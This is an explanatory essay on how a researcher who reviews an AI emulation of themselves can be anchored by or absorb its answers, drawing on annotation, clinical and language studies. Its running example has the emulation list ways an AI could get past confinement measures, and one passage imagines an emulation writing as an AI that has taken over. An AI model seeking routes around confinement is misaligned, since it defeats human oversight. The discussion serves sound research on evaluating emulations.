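# How Reviewing an AI Emulation Can Change the Researcher It Is Checked Against

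## Why the living researcher is the reference, and what the check assumes

An AI emulation of a researcher is a system, in practice a large language model, trained or prompted to produce what that person would produce, including on problems they have never written about. The idea has attracted interest in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Alignment has few experienced researchers, and many copies of the best of them, working at machine speed, would be very useful if the copies were good. The obvious person to ask whether a copy is good is the researcher it imitates. We call the living researcher the *original* and the AI system the *emulation*.

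### A proposal to copy researchers from their writings

A short and concrete version of the idea is *Project “MIRI as a Service”*, which the user RomanS had posted by March 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of alignment takes place. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the group around the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. RomanS first describes uploading the minds of consenting researchers and running thousands of accelerated copies, which is not yet possible, and then offers a "poor-man's version". This version involves collecting everything the person has ever written and fine-tuning the best available language model on it, which means continuing the model's training on that text until its output resembles the text. The process is repeated when a better model comes out. The suggested uses include finding ways around a set of confinement measures,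 summarising a technical paper for newspaper readers, and explaining how a newcomer's simple solution to alignment could go terribly wrong.

As a first proof of concept, RomanS suggests only prompting a model to be the world's top alignment expert, one who thinks Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom are right about the risk. This prompt describes a school of thought more than a person, and a model can imitate the school well while imitating a particular researcher badly.

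The argument for imitation is that an accurate emulation does no worse than the researchers would have done, and does it sooner. The main worry is that a language model predicts text rather than running a copy of the person. To produce an essay the researcher would write in 2050, it has to extrapolate far beyond its training data. If it extrapolates very well, it may predict that an AI system has taken over by then, and write what that system would publish under the researcher's name. Requests close to the present are safer. One reply to this worry on LessWrong keeps every request close to the present by having the emulated researcher wake up repeatedly at roughly the same date, with a written record of all previous work but no memory of doing it. The commenter adds that the AI can occasionally query the real researcher to check that its predictions are still on track.

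A commenter under *Project “MIRI as a Service”* wanted a more systematic check. It would put the same questions to the emulation and the researcher, measure how far their answers differ, and have the researcher rate how good a substitute the model is on several dimensions.

### Fidelity, and why the original has to judge it

*Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) defines this kind of system generally as an algorithm that learns from one specific individual's data in some domain to predict and simulate that person's behaviour in new situations there. Unlike a deepfake, which is a fixed performance prepared in advance, a mimetic model has to generate behaviour in response to whatever it meets. It involves four parties: the target, whose behaviour it simulates; the creator, who builds it; the operator, who uses it; and the interactor, who engages with it. *Fidelity*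 is how accurately the model matches the target, which for an emulation means how closely its output matches what the original would have produced.

It is hard to check whether an emulation's answer is what the researcher would have produced. *Mimetic Models* uses chess as one of its best-developed examples, and chess has complete records of each player's moves. A model's creator can hold back some of a player's games and count how often the model picks the player's move. A researcher's archive allows the same test on old questions, since the creator can hold back an unpublished memo and see whether the emulation arrives at the same answer. But people want the emulation for new questions, which have no such record. Only the living researcher can supply the missing answer or say whether the emulation's answer is good enough.

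McIlroy-Young and colleagues treat people operating models of themselves as a separate case, for instance to answer more e-mail than they could handle alone. Reviewing one's own emulation goes further, because the target of the model is also the person interacting with it. When a chess player practises against a model of a rival, the practice may change the player but not the rival. In review, reading the emulation's output may change the researcher, who also defines the right answer.

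### One review round, step by step

Neither LessWrong comment lays down a procedure. A workable *review round* could go like this:

1. Someone other than the original picks a question that the original has not answered in any text the emulation trained on. The confinement example would serve: here are the precautions around an AI system, so how might it get past them?
2. The emulation writes an answer.
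3. The original judges the answer blind, that is, without knowing where it came from. The organisers mix the emulation's answers with others, say from a colleague imitating the original or from an unadapted model, and strip off the labels.
4. The organisers turn the judgments into a score. It may be an average rating, the share of answers the original accepts as their own, or a distance between the emulation's answer and one the original wrote.
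5. Engineers retrain the emulation on the scores and on any corrections the original made, and the next round begins.

An essay on Arbital, a site for explanatory articles on alignment and mathematics, provides a rationale for the blind judgment. By the essay's natural standard, a model is adequate if a judge, ideally one as competent as whoever built the model, finds it hard to tell the model from the real system by inputs and outputs alone. The judge must also be able to detect the differences that matter. The original researcher is probably the best judge available at the start, but after reviewing two hundred of the emulation's answers, a researcher who has picked up some of its habits will be worse at noticing them.

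Blinding does not help with this, because it hides only the source of an answer, and its content might still influence the researcher.

The check can score the emulation by measuring the distance between its answer and the original researcher's, or by asking the researcher to rate its answer. Measuring the distance requires the researcher to write their own answer, which takes the hours the emulation was meant to save. A rating takes minutes, but the researcher then reads the emulation's answer before forming their own, and that order alone tends to raise the score.

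### How good imitations of individuals are now

The fidelity tests that bear most closely on the proposal used novelists and survey respondents, not alignment researchers. (The automated alignment researchers in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) are nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 with research tools, general agents and not emulations of named people.)

The results on style are strong. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and several AI models compose excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Readers then saw unlabelled pairs, one human and one AI, and chose the excerpt closer to the author's style. When the models had only instructions and examples, the 28 readers with the same professional training as the writers strongly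 preferred the human imitations. The odds of their choosing the AI excerpt were 0.16 times the odds of their choosing the human one. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, at a median cost of $81 per author, that ratio rose to 8.16, with a predicted win rate of 74% for the AI. Of the 30 fine-tuned author models, 29 were preferred on style more than half the time.

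Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about emulations. The judges were readers other than the imitated authors, and the rival texts were imitations by other people, so the experiment shows only that fine-tuned models imitate better than skilled human imitators do. The prompts also specified the content in detail, so the experiment did not test whether a model would choose to say what the author would have said, which is most of what people want from an emulated researcher.

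The results for content are much poorer. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) re-examines the accuracy that earlier studies reported for simulated survey respondents. It splits each person's answer into the average answer of all respondents and that person's deviation from the average. Suppose support for a policy averages 60 out of 100 and one respondent answers 75. A model that predicts 60 for everybody is 15 points off for this respondent but closer for many others, so its average error can be fairly low even though it has no information about any individual. In all four datasets examined, predicting the average for everybody scored higher than the language models did. The models' predicted deviations accounted for between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variance in the real ones.

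Some of a person's deviation is noise, which no emulation could match. To measure the noise, Ahn and colleagues used a survey in which the same people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. They found that 61.2% of the variance in deviations was stable. Only 6.4 percentage points of this came from a general tendency to answer high or low. The other 54.8 were specific to the combination of person and question, as when somebody likes jazz more and coriander less than most people do. The model recovered about a tenth of that specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

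More information about the person helped a little. In one dataset, the share of variance explained rose from 0.10% with an empty description to 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with each participant's full record of earlier surveys. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better. Fine-tuning on human answers widened the spread of the predictions to nearly the human range, but the simulated people matched their originals less well. Recovery of the specific part fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points in one dataset and from 5.67 to 0.52 in the other.

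The figure of a tenth probably does not carry over to a researcher. These descriptions held demographics, personality scores and old survey answers, whereas a researcher's archive may contain hundreds of pages on the very topic of the question. Relevance matters, since the model recovered roughly a quarter of the specific part on ten questions about support for policies and less than 1% on 29 others. The fine-tuned models also learned from many participants at once, while RomanS would train on one person. The split between the average answer and the specific part does carry over well. For an alignment question, the average answer corresponds to what a well-read member of the field would say. An emulation that gives the field's answer in the original's style will agree with the original much of the time, but it will fail where the original departs from the field, and those departures are the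 reason for copying this researcher and not another.

Simulated people can also differ from real ones in how they reason. Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, gave 473 adults and several sets of simulated people the same questionnaires and trick problems. One problem asks how much dirt is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. Many people answer 27 cubic feet, but a hole contains no dirt. The simulated people described their personalities much as their profiles specified, but all those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored full marks on the trick problems, however unreflective their profiles were. With three other models, 49 to 85% of the simulated people scored full marks, compared with under 10% of the human sample. The simulations used short profiles rather than archives, so we can infer little from these results about a well-built emulation of one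 scholar. Still, a faithful emulation would reproduce the original's characteristic mistakes, so a model that silently corrects them is unfaithful even when it is right.

Users of imitation prompts report something similar. In a later LessWrong discussion, *Why there is still one instance of Eliezer Yudkowsky*, one participant who often asks models to comment on drafts as Yudkowsky finds that the answers lack Yudkowsky's "extreme unique insight", and suspects that a good model would need a thousand pages of his unedited thoughts. Enthusiasts are more hopeful, and at least one runs a replica of himself on about eight megabytes of his own text and reports that it can sometimes think as he does. He made that judgment himself, after using the replica for a long time.

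An emulation built with present methods may therefore sound like the researcher and still get the content wrong, with errors that lean toward the field's usual view or toward tidier reasoning than the researcher's own. The researcher can easily adopt these errors, because they are plausible and the familiar voice raises little suspicion.

### The assumption under test

A review round measures the difference between the emulation and the original researcher as the researcher is now, called the *measured gap*. Project managers can safely read a shrinking gap as an improving emulation only if the review does not move the original toward the emulation. Researchers change their minds for many reasons, so the review's effect is judged against how the same person would be after the same months of reading, arguing and experimenting without seeing the emulation's answers.

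Suppose the researcher gives a confinement scheme a 30% chance of holding, and the emulation, answering as the researcher, gives it 50%. Ten rounds later, the researcher answers 42% and the emulation 48%. The gap has fallen by 14 points, from 20 to 6. The researcher's change accounts for 12 of those points and the emulation's for 2. The score alone isn't enough to tell whether the emulation or a good paper changed the researcher's answer.

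Reviewing an emulation's output can affect the original researcher in several ways. *Anchoring* is the influence of a suggested answer on a person's judgment of that same item. It can distort a score and then fade within hours. *Carry-over* is an effect that persists on new items after the AI text is out of sight. *Absorption* is a lasting change in the original toward the emulation, caused by exposure to its output. It includes improvements as well as losses, because an original who learns something true from the emulation has still changed. Which version of the researcher the emulation ought to match is a separate question. Telling these effects apart requires a record that the emulation has not influenced. A *frozen baseline* preserves the original's work and answers from before the first exposure. *Sealed answers* are ones the original gives to a question before seeing the emulation's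 answer, and the organisers then keep them away from the original and out of the training data.

No published experiment appears to have tested this assumption directly by following a researcher through repeated review of their own emulation. The nearest evidence concerns people who read, wrote with or graded text from AI systems that were not built to resemble them. A faithful emulation gives the researcher less to absorb, since most of its answers are ones the researcher would have given anyway. But the resemblance may also make the researcher less wary of the answers that differ, and it is hard to say in advance which effect is larger.

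## Seeing the emulation's answer first raises its score

When the original researcher reads the emulation's answer before forming their own, anchoring tends to pull their reply toward it. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that even an uninformative number can bias people's estimates. An emulation's answer is probably a stronger anchor than an arbitrary number, because it comes with reasons and is often close to what the researcher might have said.

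The best measurements of this effect come from annotation, in which people label text from a set list. Engineers use these labels as the reference and score a model by how well its own labels match them. To save effort, many projects have annotators correct a model's labels instead of labeling the text from scratch. These annotators see the model's answer before they decide on the right one, as the original researcher does in a review round that asks for ratings or corrections.

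### How much the score rises

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the effect using over 7,000 annotations by 410 crowdworkers. The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about the pandemic and vaccination. Annotators marked which of 20 themes each excerpt touched on, such as the influence of family and friends on a health decision. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. The control group saw no suggestions. The other annotators saw GPT-4's labels in one of three forms: a list headed "Suggested tags", the same list with a note that the tags came from AI, or labels already highlighted on the answer form.

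GPT-4 labelled each excerpt only once, so only the people's labels could differ between comparisons. The control group's majority agreed with 40% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 81–87%, depending on the form, for people who had seen the suggestions. When Schroeder and colleagues counted only the themes that all five annotators had chosen, agreement was 8% in the control group and 28–38% among those who had seen the suggestions.

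They also calculated an F1 score, a common measure of how well a model's labels match a reference. It combines *precision*, the share of the model's labels that the reference also contains, with *recall*, the share of the reference's labels that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model gives ten labels and six of them are among the eight in the reference, its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 score is about 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4's average F1 score over the 20 themes was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. The average for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the annotators saw Llama's suggestions instead. An engineer who saw only the higher score would think much better of the model, even though it had not changed.

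GPT-4's score rose by about 0.18 on average on the five themes where it had agreed most with the control group, and by about 0.43 on the five where it had agreed least. Low scores have more room to rise, which explains some of the difference. Still, if the same pattern holds for emulations, review will inflate an emulation's score most on the questions where it differs most from the original, which are the ones a fidelity check is meant to find.

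Telling annotators that the tags came from AI made little difference. Those who were told found the suggestions about as helpful as the other annotators did, and their agreement with GPT-4 stayed within the same 81–87% range. Researchers might react differently to learning that a text comes from a copy of themselves, which is a much more personal disclosure.

Rushing does not seem to explain the result. Annotators who saw suggestions spent at least as long on each excerpt as the control group, although they used some of that time to answer an extra question about the suggestions' quality. They failed the built-in comprehension checks no more often than the control group, and in most conditions they reported more confidence in their answers. A researcher who reviews carefully and feels sure of the verdict may therefore still be anchored by the emulation's answer.

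Crowdworkers have no particular stake in these conversations, and Schroeder and colleagues call for tests with specialists. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier, much smaller experiment in which four experts in international policy assigned topics to the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one transcript from scratch and, for another, checked and corrected GPT-4's labels. GPT-4 had a precision of 44.0% and a recall of 57.7% when compared with the labels the experts made from scratch, and 71.4% and 79.5% when compared with the labels they made after seeing its suggestions. These averages correspond to F1 scores of roughly 0.50 and 0.75, a rise fairly close to the one among crowdworkers.

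Suggestions may also affect what reviewers leave out. In a preparatory stage, the same four experts drew up the list of topics. The two who worked alone agreed on 27 topics. The two who started from GPT-4's list of 22 mostly merged or deleted entries and ended with 12. All four finally settled on a list with five topics that GPT-4 had missed entirely, including policing and surveillance, which the experts defended firmly in discussion. An original who reads a fluent answer from the emulation may likewise correct what it says and miss a consideration they would have raised themselves.

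### Whether the suggestions made the labels better

On a more favourable reading of these results, the suggestions may have reminded people of things they had overlooked, and the model scored higher because the reference had improved. Choi and colleagues reject this because the unassisted experts agreed with GPT-4 much less. That comparison is good evidence that the suggestions caused the agreement, but helpful reminders would produce the same pattern. To separate the two readings, someone has to judge the quality of the labels independently.

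*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) tested this with two parsers, Turbo and RBG, which are programs that work out how the words of a sentence depend on one another. Trained annotators produced three references for the same 360 sentences by reviewing another person's analysis, Turbo's output or RBG's output, without knowing where the analysis came from. Against the reference made from a person's analysis, the parsers scored almost the same, 82.3% for Turbo and 82.1% for RBG. But each parser scored higher than the other against the reference made by correcting its own output. Turbo scored 89.2% and RBG 84.9% against the reference made from Turbo's output, while RBG scored 87.9% and Turbo 84.4% against the one made from RBG's.

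These scores alone do not rule out that the parsers improved the labels, because each parser might have caught mistakes that people and the other parser made. But Berzak and colleagues also asked people who had worked on neither version of a sentence to rank the competing labels without knowing their source. These judges generally preferred the human-made labels. They chose the human alternative in 74–85% of cases where a reviewer had approved a label that only one parser proposed, and in 52–58% where both parsers had proposed it. So the reviewers had accepted many inferior labels, particularly ones that only the parser they were checking had proposed.

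In medicine, by contrast, suggestions have clearly helped. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 physicians difficult diagnostic cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to collaborate with them. Physicians using only conventional resources scored 75%. Those who consulted the AI after forming their own view scored 82%, and those who used it from the start scored 85%. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant. Among the physicians who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw the AI's opinion and fell in 8%, nearly always by a single point. When a model is good and the questions have fairly clear answers, much of the shift toward the model's answers can be improvement.

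Experts follow bad suggestions too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial in which 44 physicians diagnosed six cases after 20 hours of training in how to use and critically evaluate AI. Half of them received ChatGPT-4o recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the physicians whose recommendations contained no planted errors. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. Because both groups could use it, the gap reflects both the harm of wrong advice and the loss of correct advice.

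Experience offers some protection against being swayed by an AI's answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms shown alongside a supposed AI system's ratings. When the system's rating was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures give little reason to expect an original to be immune, even though they are about as experienced a judge of their own thinking as anyone could find.

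*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), the most recent of these trials, tested a remedy. It gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate errors. Some physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much the newer model influenced the physicians. It suggests that a warning about a particular answer can help where a general notice that AI was involved does little. Such a warning would be hard to produce for an emulation, because other models can check whether an answer is correct much more easily than whether a particular researcher would have given it.

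Nobody appears to have repeated the crowdworker experiment on a similar scale with experts labelling open-ended material. So for an emulated researcher, the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

### Why a better answer can be the wrong reference

The dispute about quality matters a great deal in a hospital but much less in a fidelity check. Whether a patient has a disease doesn't depend on what the physician concludes, so researchers can tell a helpful suggestion from a harmful one. The standard for fidelity is the original researcher's unaided answer, right or wrong.

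Suppose the original researcher, working alone, would have found four ways around the confinement measures and missed a fifth. The emulation finds all five. The researcher reads its answer, sees that the fifth would work, and sincerely reports that they would have given the same list. The emulation then receives full marks on a question where it differed from the researcher. The longer list is better, and a user might well prefer it, but with that list as the reference, the score no longer measures how closely the emulation resembles the researcher.

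The emulation can also get credit for a match after making the original's answer worse. Current imitations tend to give the field's usual answer, even where the original would have objected to it. If the original reads that answer first, they may find it reasonable enough to approve, and their objection is never recorded. Retraining on that approval would then train the emulation to present the usual view as the original's.

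Annotation differs from reviewing research, which makes it hard to estimate the size of this effect for a researcher reviewing an emulation. Choosing labels from a list is a smaller task than judging an argument, and most annotators come to an excerpt without a prior opinion. A researcher has settled views on some questions and will probably notice when an emulation contradicts them. On a new problem, the researcher may have no view yet, and several answers may seem plausible. The New York excerpts also seemed to have several plausible answers, since annotators working independently reached only low to medium agreement on which themes applied.

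### What writing an answer first prevents

The simplest protection is for the original researcher to answer before seeing the emulation's text, so that the text cannot anchor the answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this order in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's predictions together with the image. Others recorded provisional diagnoses before seeing the predictions and could then revise them. Those who answered first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their diagnoses afterwards. The extra step did not lengthen the radiologists' task, though it would take a researcher more time.

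The predictions also had minimal influence for critical or life-threatening findings. An original may similarly keep their own view on the points they care about most but accept the emulation's on details. A fidelity score that counts every point equally would still rise.

Answering first helps only if the organisers score the first version. In the diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues, 14 of the physicians who answered first had no further conversation with the AI after reading its opinion, but all 14 still changed something in their answers. The physicians' answers also anchored the AI. It had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but in a sample of cases its analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. An emulation that can read the original's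 answer could score well by copying it, so one purpose of sealed answers is to hide each side's answer from the other until both have finished.

Writing first does not prevent carry-over, because the original reads the emulation's answer to one question before answering the next. The experiment with crowdworkers could not detect this effect because each annotator worked either with suggestions or without them. The experiment with policy experts used a crossover design. Each expert labelled one transcript with suggestions and one without, and each transcript went to two experts, one under each condition. The percentages below show how much each expert agreed with GPT-4, corrected for chance agreement.

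| Expert | Saw suggestions in the preparatory stage | First transcript | Second transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | D6, unassisted: 50.2% | D8, assisted: 68.9% |
| 2 | Yes | D5, unassisted: 36.6% | D7, assisted: 70.7% |
| 3 | No | D6, assisted: 62.2% | D8, unassisted: 59.6% |
| 4 | No | D5, assisted: 84.4% | D7, unassisted: 29.0% |

All four experts agreed with GPT-4 more when they had its suggestions. If the suggestions also affected later work, experts 3 and 4, who had just finished an assisted transcript, should have agreed with GPT-4 more on their unassisted transcripts than experts 1 and 2 did. The averages are close, at 44.3% and 43.4%, which might look like evidence against this effect.

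It is very weak evidence. Experts 3 and 4 differ by about 30 points on those transcripts, and since each worked on a different one, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the expert and how much from the text. Experts 1 and 2 are a poor comparison group because they had already worked with GPT-4's suggestions in the preparatory stage. All four also used a topic list that they had built partly from GPT-4's. Choi and colleagues had about 176 paragraphs under each condition, so chance differences between paragraphs are unlikely to explain the overall effect, but only four people labeled them. A proper test would have many people label new material without help, after some had worked with suggestions and others had spent the same time working without them.

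In the confinement example, an original writes 30% before reading the emulation's estimate of 50%. A week later they consider a similar scheme, again answering before they see the emulation's estimate. They would have given 30% again if they had never read the emulation's work, but they write 38% because some of its earlier reasons for optimism have stayed with them. The original has moved toward the emulation, even though anchoring affected neither answer.

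## Wording and style: what people keep after the AI text is gone

Carry-over is easiest to look for in wording, because words can be counted. But discussions of the subject often conflate two findings. The first is that text people write with an AI system's help resembles the system's own text, which can happen even when the writer's habits have not changed. The second is that people's unassisted language also seems to have moved toward AI text, and only this would be carry-over.

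### Writing with the AI text on the screen

In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and write two responses to it, one with an AI suggestion on the screen and one without. The suggestion was a complete answer in the analytical task and a list of key points with a proposed structure in the creative task. Any two texts about the same story will overlap somewhat, so Welzel and Vincent also compared the suggestion with the unassisted responses, whose writers had never seen it. The table gives the average similarity to the suggestion with and without help, and the difference within each task in standard deviations.

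| Similarity in | Without suggestion | With suggestion | Difference, complete answer | Difference, key points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Structure | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Sentiment | 0.040 | 0.092 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

People who saw a suggestion wrote texts that were closer to it in words, structure and sentiment. Their texts were also closer in meaning, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.086). Complete answers had the clearest effects, but everyone who saw one was also doing the analytical task, which may be part of the reason.

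Of the 37 participants who said they had used the suggestion, 22 described taking direction from it and only 10 mentioned its wording. But the measurements showed clearer changes in wording than in meaning, although automatic measures of meaning are crude. Welzel and Vincent built an editor to make this borrowing visible. As people typed, a side panel showed how closely their draft matched any AI text they had pasted in. Of the four students who tried it, one saw a bar jump after pasting something, another worked to push the bars down, and a third concluded that he could rely on the AI more. A researcher reviewing their own emulation would find this display hard to interpret, because a faithful emulation writes like them and the bars would be high even if they had never seen its text.

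In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, randomly assigning 45 to write without AI and 55 to have access to GPT-4o-mini. About half of those with access used it lightly or not at all, and the rest had it generate much of the text. Compared with the control group, these heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. Their essays also contained about half as many pronouns and more often took a neutral position. The light users' ratings resembled the control group's.

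Access to the AI was random, but participants chose how heavily to use it, so the heavy users may have differed from the others from the start. Still, the heavy users could tell that the essay did not sound like them, so they apparently kept their sense of their own voice even though their text had changed, at least for the length of one essay.

AI editing can also make people's own writing more uniform and change its meaning. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had three language models polish texts from before ChatGPT. The variation in complexity between texts fell by 21–50%, while their meaning stayed close to the original by an automatic measure. Abdulhai and colleagues, however, give an example in which the meaning changed. A student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars do not outweigh the drawbacks and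 that "perhaps" America is not ready for them. The researchers asked Claude Haiku only to correct the grammar, but it reversed the comparison and deleted the "perhaps". Two texts can be very similar overall even if one lacks a hedge that the researcher chose carefully.

Researchers' published writing shows the same influence. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compares over 37,000 papers on natural language processing from before and after ChatGPT's release, and finds changes much like those language models make when improving a passage. A researcher's recent papers may therefore contain AI phrasing that the researcher never adopted as a habit. If the organisers use those papers as the reference, an emulation can look more faithful in style even though neither it nor the researcher has changed.

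### Speech since ChatGPT's release

Unscripted speech is better evidence of carry-over, because speakers can't paste in AI text. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since expanded considerably), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues had ChatGPT's models edit human-written texts, then scored each word by how much more often it appeared after the editing. "Delve" scored highest. They then measured the share of podcast episodes that contained each word each month, using 824,634 episodes that a classifier had identified as spontaneous conversation.

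A word might have become more common even without ChatGPT. To account for this, Yakura and colleagues built a *synthetic control* for each word ChatGPT favours. They took words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids and weighted them so that their combined use closely matched the favoured word's use in the six years before ChatGPT's release. Their combined use after the release estimates how common the favoured word would have been if ChatGPT had never come out.

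In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% above its control between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%. The rise was 31% in business podcasts and 32% in education podcasts, though the education result was not quite statistically significant. It was a weak 9% in podcasts in general, and sports podcasts showed a slight fall. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly, and 8 became less common, 2 of them clearly. The team found no such rise when it repeated the analysis with earlier, invented release dates. A similar pattern appeared in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, but many of those speakers work from scripts or notes that ChatGPT may have helped to write.

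Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and later fell to 15% below the control in science and technology podcasts. By then the word had become a well-known sign of AI text, and newer models used it less. Other favoured words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) ran a smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, and drew more cautious conclusions. They collected 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022 for each show, and compared 20 words that AI systems overuse with 87 of their synonyms. The weighted average of the log frequency ratios was 0.210 for the overused words, a rise of about 23%, and 0.033 for the synonyms, a rise of about 3% that was not statistically significant.

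Of the 20 words, five rose significantly, though "delve" did not, and two, "crucial" and "realm", fell significantly. "Align" rose by 37%, perhaps because podcasters were talking more about aligning AI systems. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the overall shift, since many of the words AI favours were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. The synthetic controls and invented release dates answer that objection fairly well, but they depend on ChatGPT not having changed how often people used the control words.

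### From a population to one person

Even if ChatGPT caused the whole rise, these trends cannot show that a particular speaker picked up a style from a particular source. Yakura and colleagues counted episodes that contained a word, so a 44% rise could come from a minority of speakers who started using "delve". Neither study recorded how much AI text each speaker read. A podcast guest might have picked up the word from a colleague or another podcast without ever using a chatbot. Anderson and colleagues point out that stronger evidence would require following individual speakers over time and documenting their exposure.

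Hiromu Yakura told Scientific American (*ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation*) that he began the research after noticing, about a year after ChatGPT came out, that he was saying "delve" more. This is one person's observation, and he had no record of how often he had said the word before.

The newer version of the study adds an experiment that comes closer to the case of a single researcher. In it, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The team had secretly instructed the chatbot to use one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup", chosen at random for each participant. After each of 12 rounds, participants described the picture aloud in their own words. They then spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles before describing new pictures without the chatbot.

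During the game, participants used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the other word 17% of the time. After the puzzles, the figures were 58% and 23%, so most of the effect persisted on new material. When asked, only 15 participants (3%) had noticed the pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

Because the words were chosen at random, the experiment shows that a chatbot can change how individuals speak after the conversation ends. It is a limited guide to review, since three minutes is a short delay and most people have no particular reason to prefer "cup" to "mug". A researcher who has thought hard about whether to call a model's false statement an error or a deception would probably keep to that choice, but may have given no thought to how often they write "crucially".

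### Why people take up each other's words

Psychologists call this convergence *linguistic alignment*, a term unrelated to aligning AI systems. In an early demonstration from 1987, Garrod and Anderson had pairs of people play a maze game, and the partners settled on a common way of describing locations. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism, and *Lexical alignment in triadic communication* notes that the competing accounts differ on how much speakers tailor what they say to a particular listener.

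Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed that alignment is largely automatic. Hearing or reading a word or sentence structure activates it in memory, which makes it easier to produce next time. Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark emphasised cooperation instead. On their account, two people who settle on a name for something form a *conceptual pact*, which *The Flexibility of Conceptual Pacts* (Ibarra and Tanenhaus, 2016) describes as a temporary agreement on how to think of it. Work reviewed in *Global Similarities and Multifaceted Differences in the Production of Partner-Specific Referential Pacts* supports this view, finding that speakers are less likely to keep an agreed term when they talk to a new partner.

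If alignment is automatic, the emulation's wording should appear in everything the original writes, including papers and private notes. If it depends on a pact, the original might use the emulation's terms inside the project and drop them elsewhere. The participants in the picture game kept the chatbot's words when describing pictures for a future human player, which is hard to explain by a pact with the chatbot alone. But both mechanisms may operate, in which case judging by the answers an original writes for the project would overstate how much their writing has changed in general.

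People also adapt their language to partners who might struggle to understand them. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment in which Mandarin speakers adopted a partner's way of describing pictures more when the partner was a child or a non-native speaker. Earlier studies found that people aligned strongly with computers, but they believed the computers were limited. A researcher who thinks well of the emulation has less reason to accommodate it, so any alignment during review probably comes mostly from the automatic process.

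That process can happen without a conversation. *Children's Adaption to Input Change Using an Abstract Syntactic Representation* explains, in its account of the research on adults, that people are more likely to produce a sentence structure after understanding a sentence that uses it, even if they don't repeat the sentence. An original who only reads and rates the emulation's answers is still exposed to its style.

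Most measurements of how long alignment lasts follow a single session. Qiu, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical alignment persists across a 12 h interval*, tested 82 people and found that they still favoured their partner's words 12 hours later, whether or not they had slept in between. Resende, Carl and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating syntactic priming cumulative effects in MT-human interaction*, studied sentence structure in 30 Brazilian speakers of English who saw translations from Google Translate. The translations used phrases like "the book cover", where Portuguese speakers tend to prefer "the cover of the book". The participants used this construction more as the session went on, and in an earlier experiment the effect had lasted until the next day.

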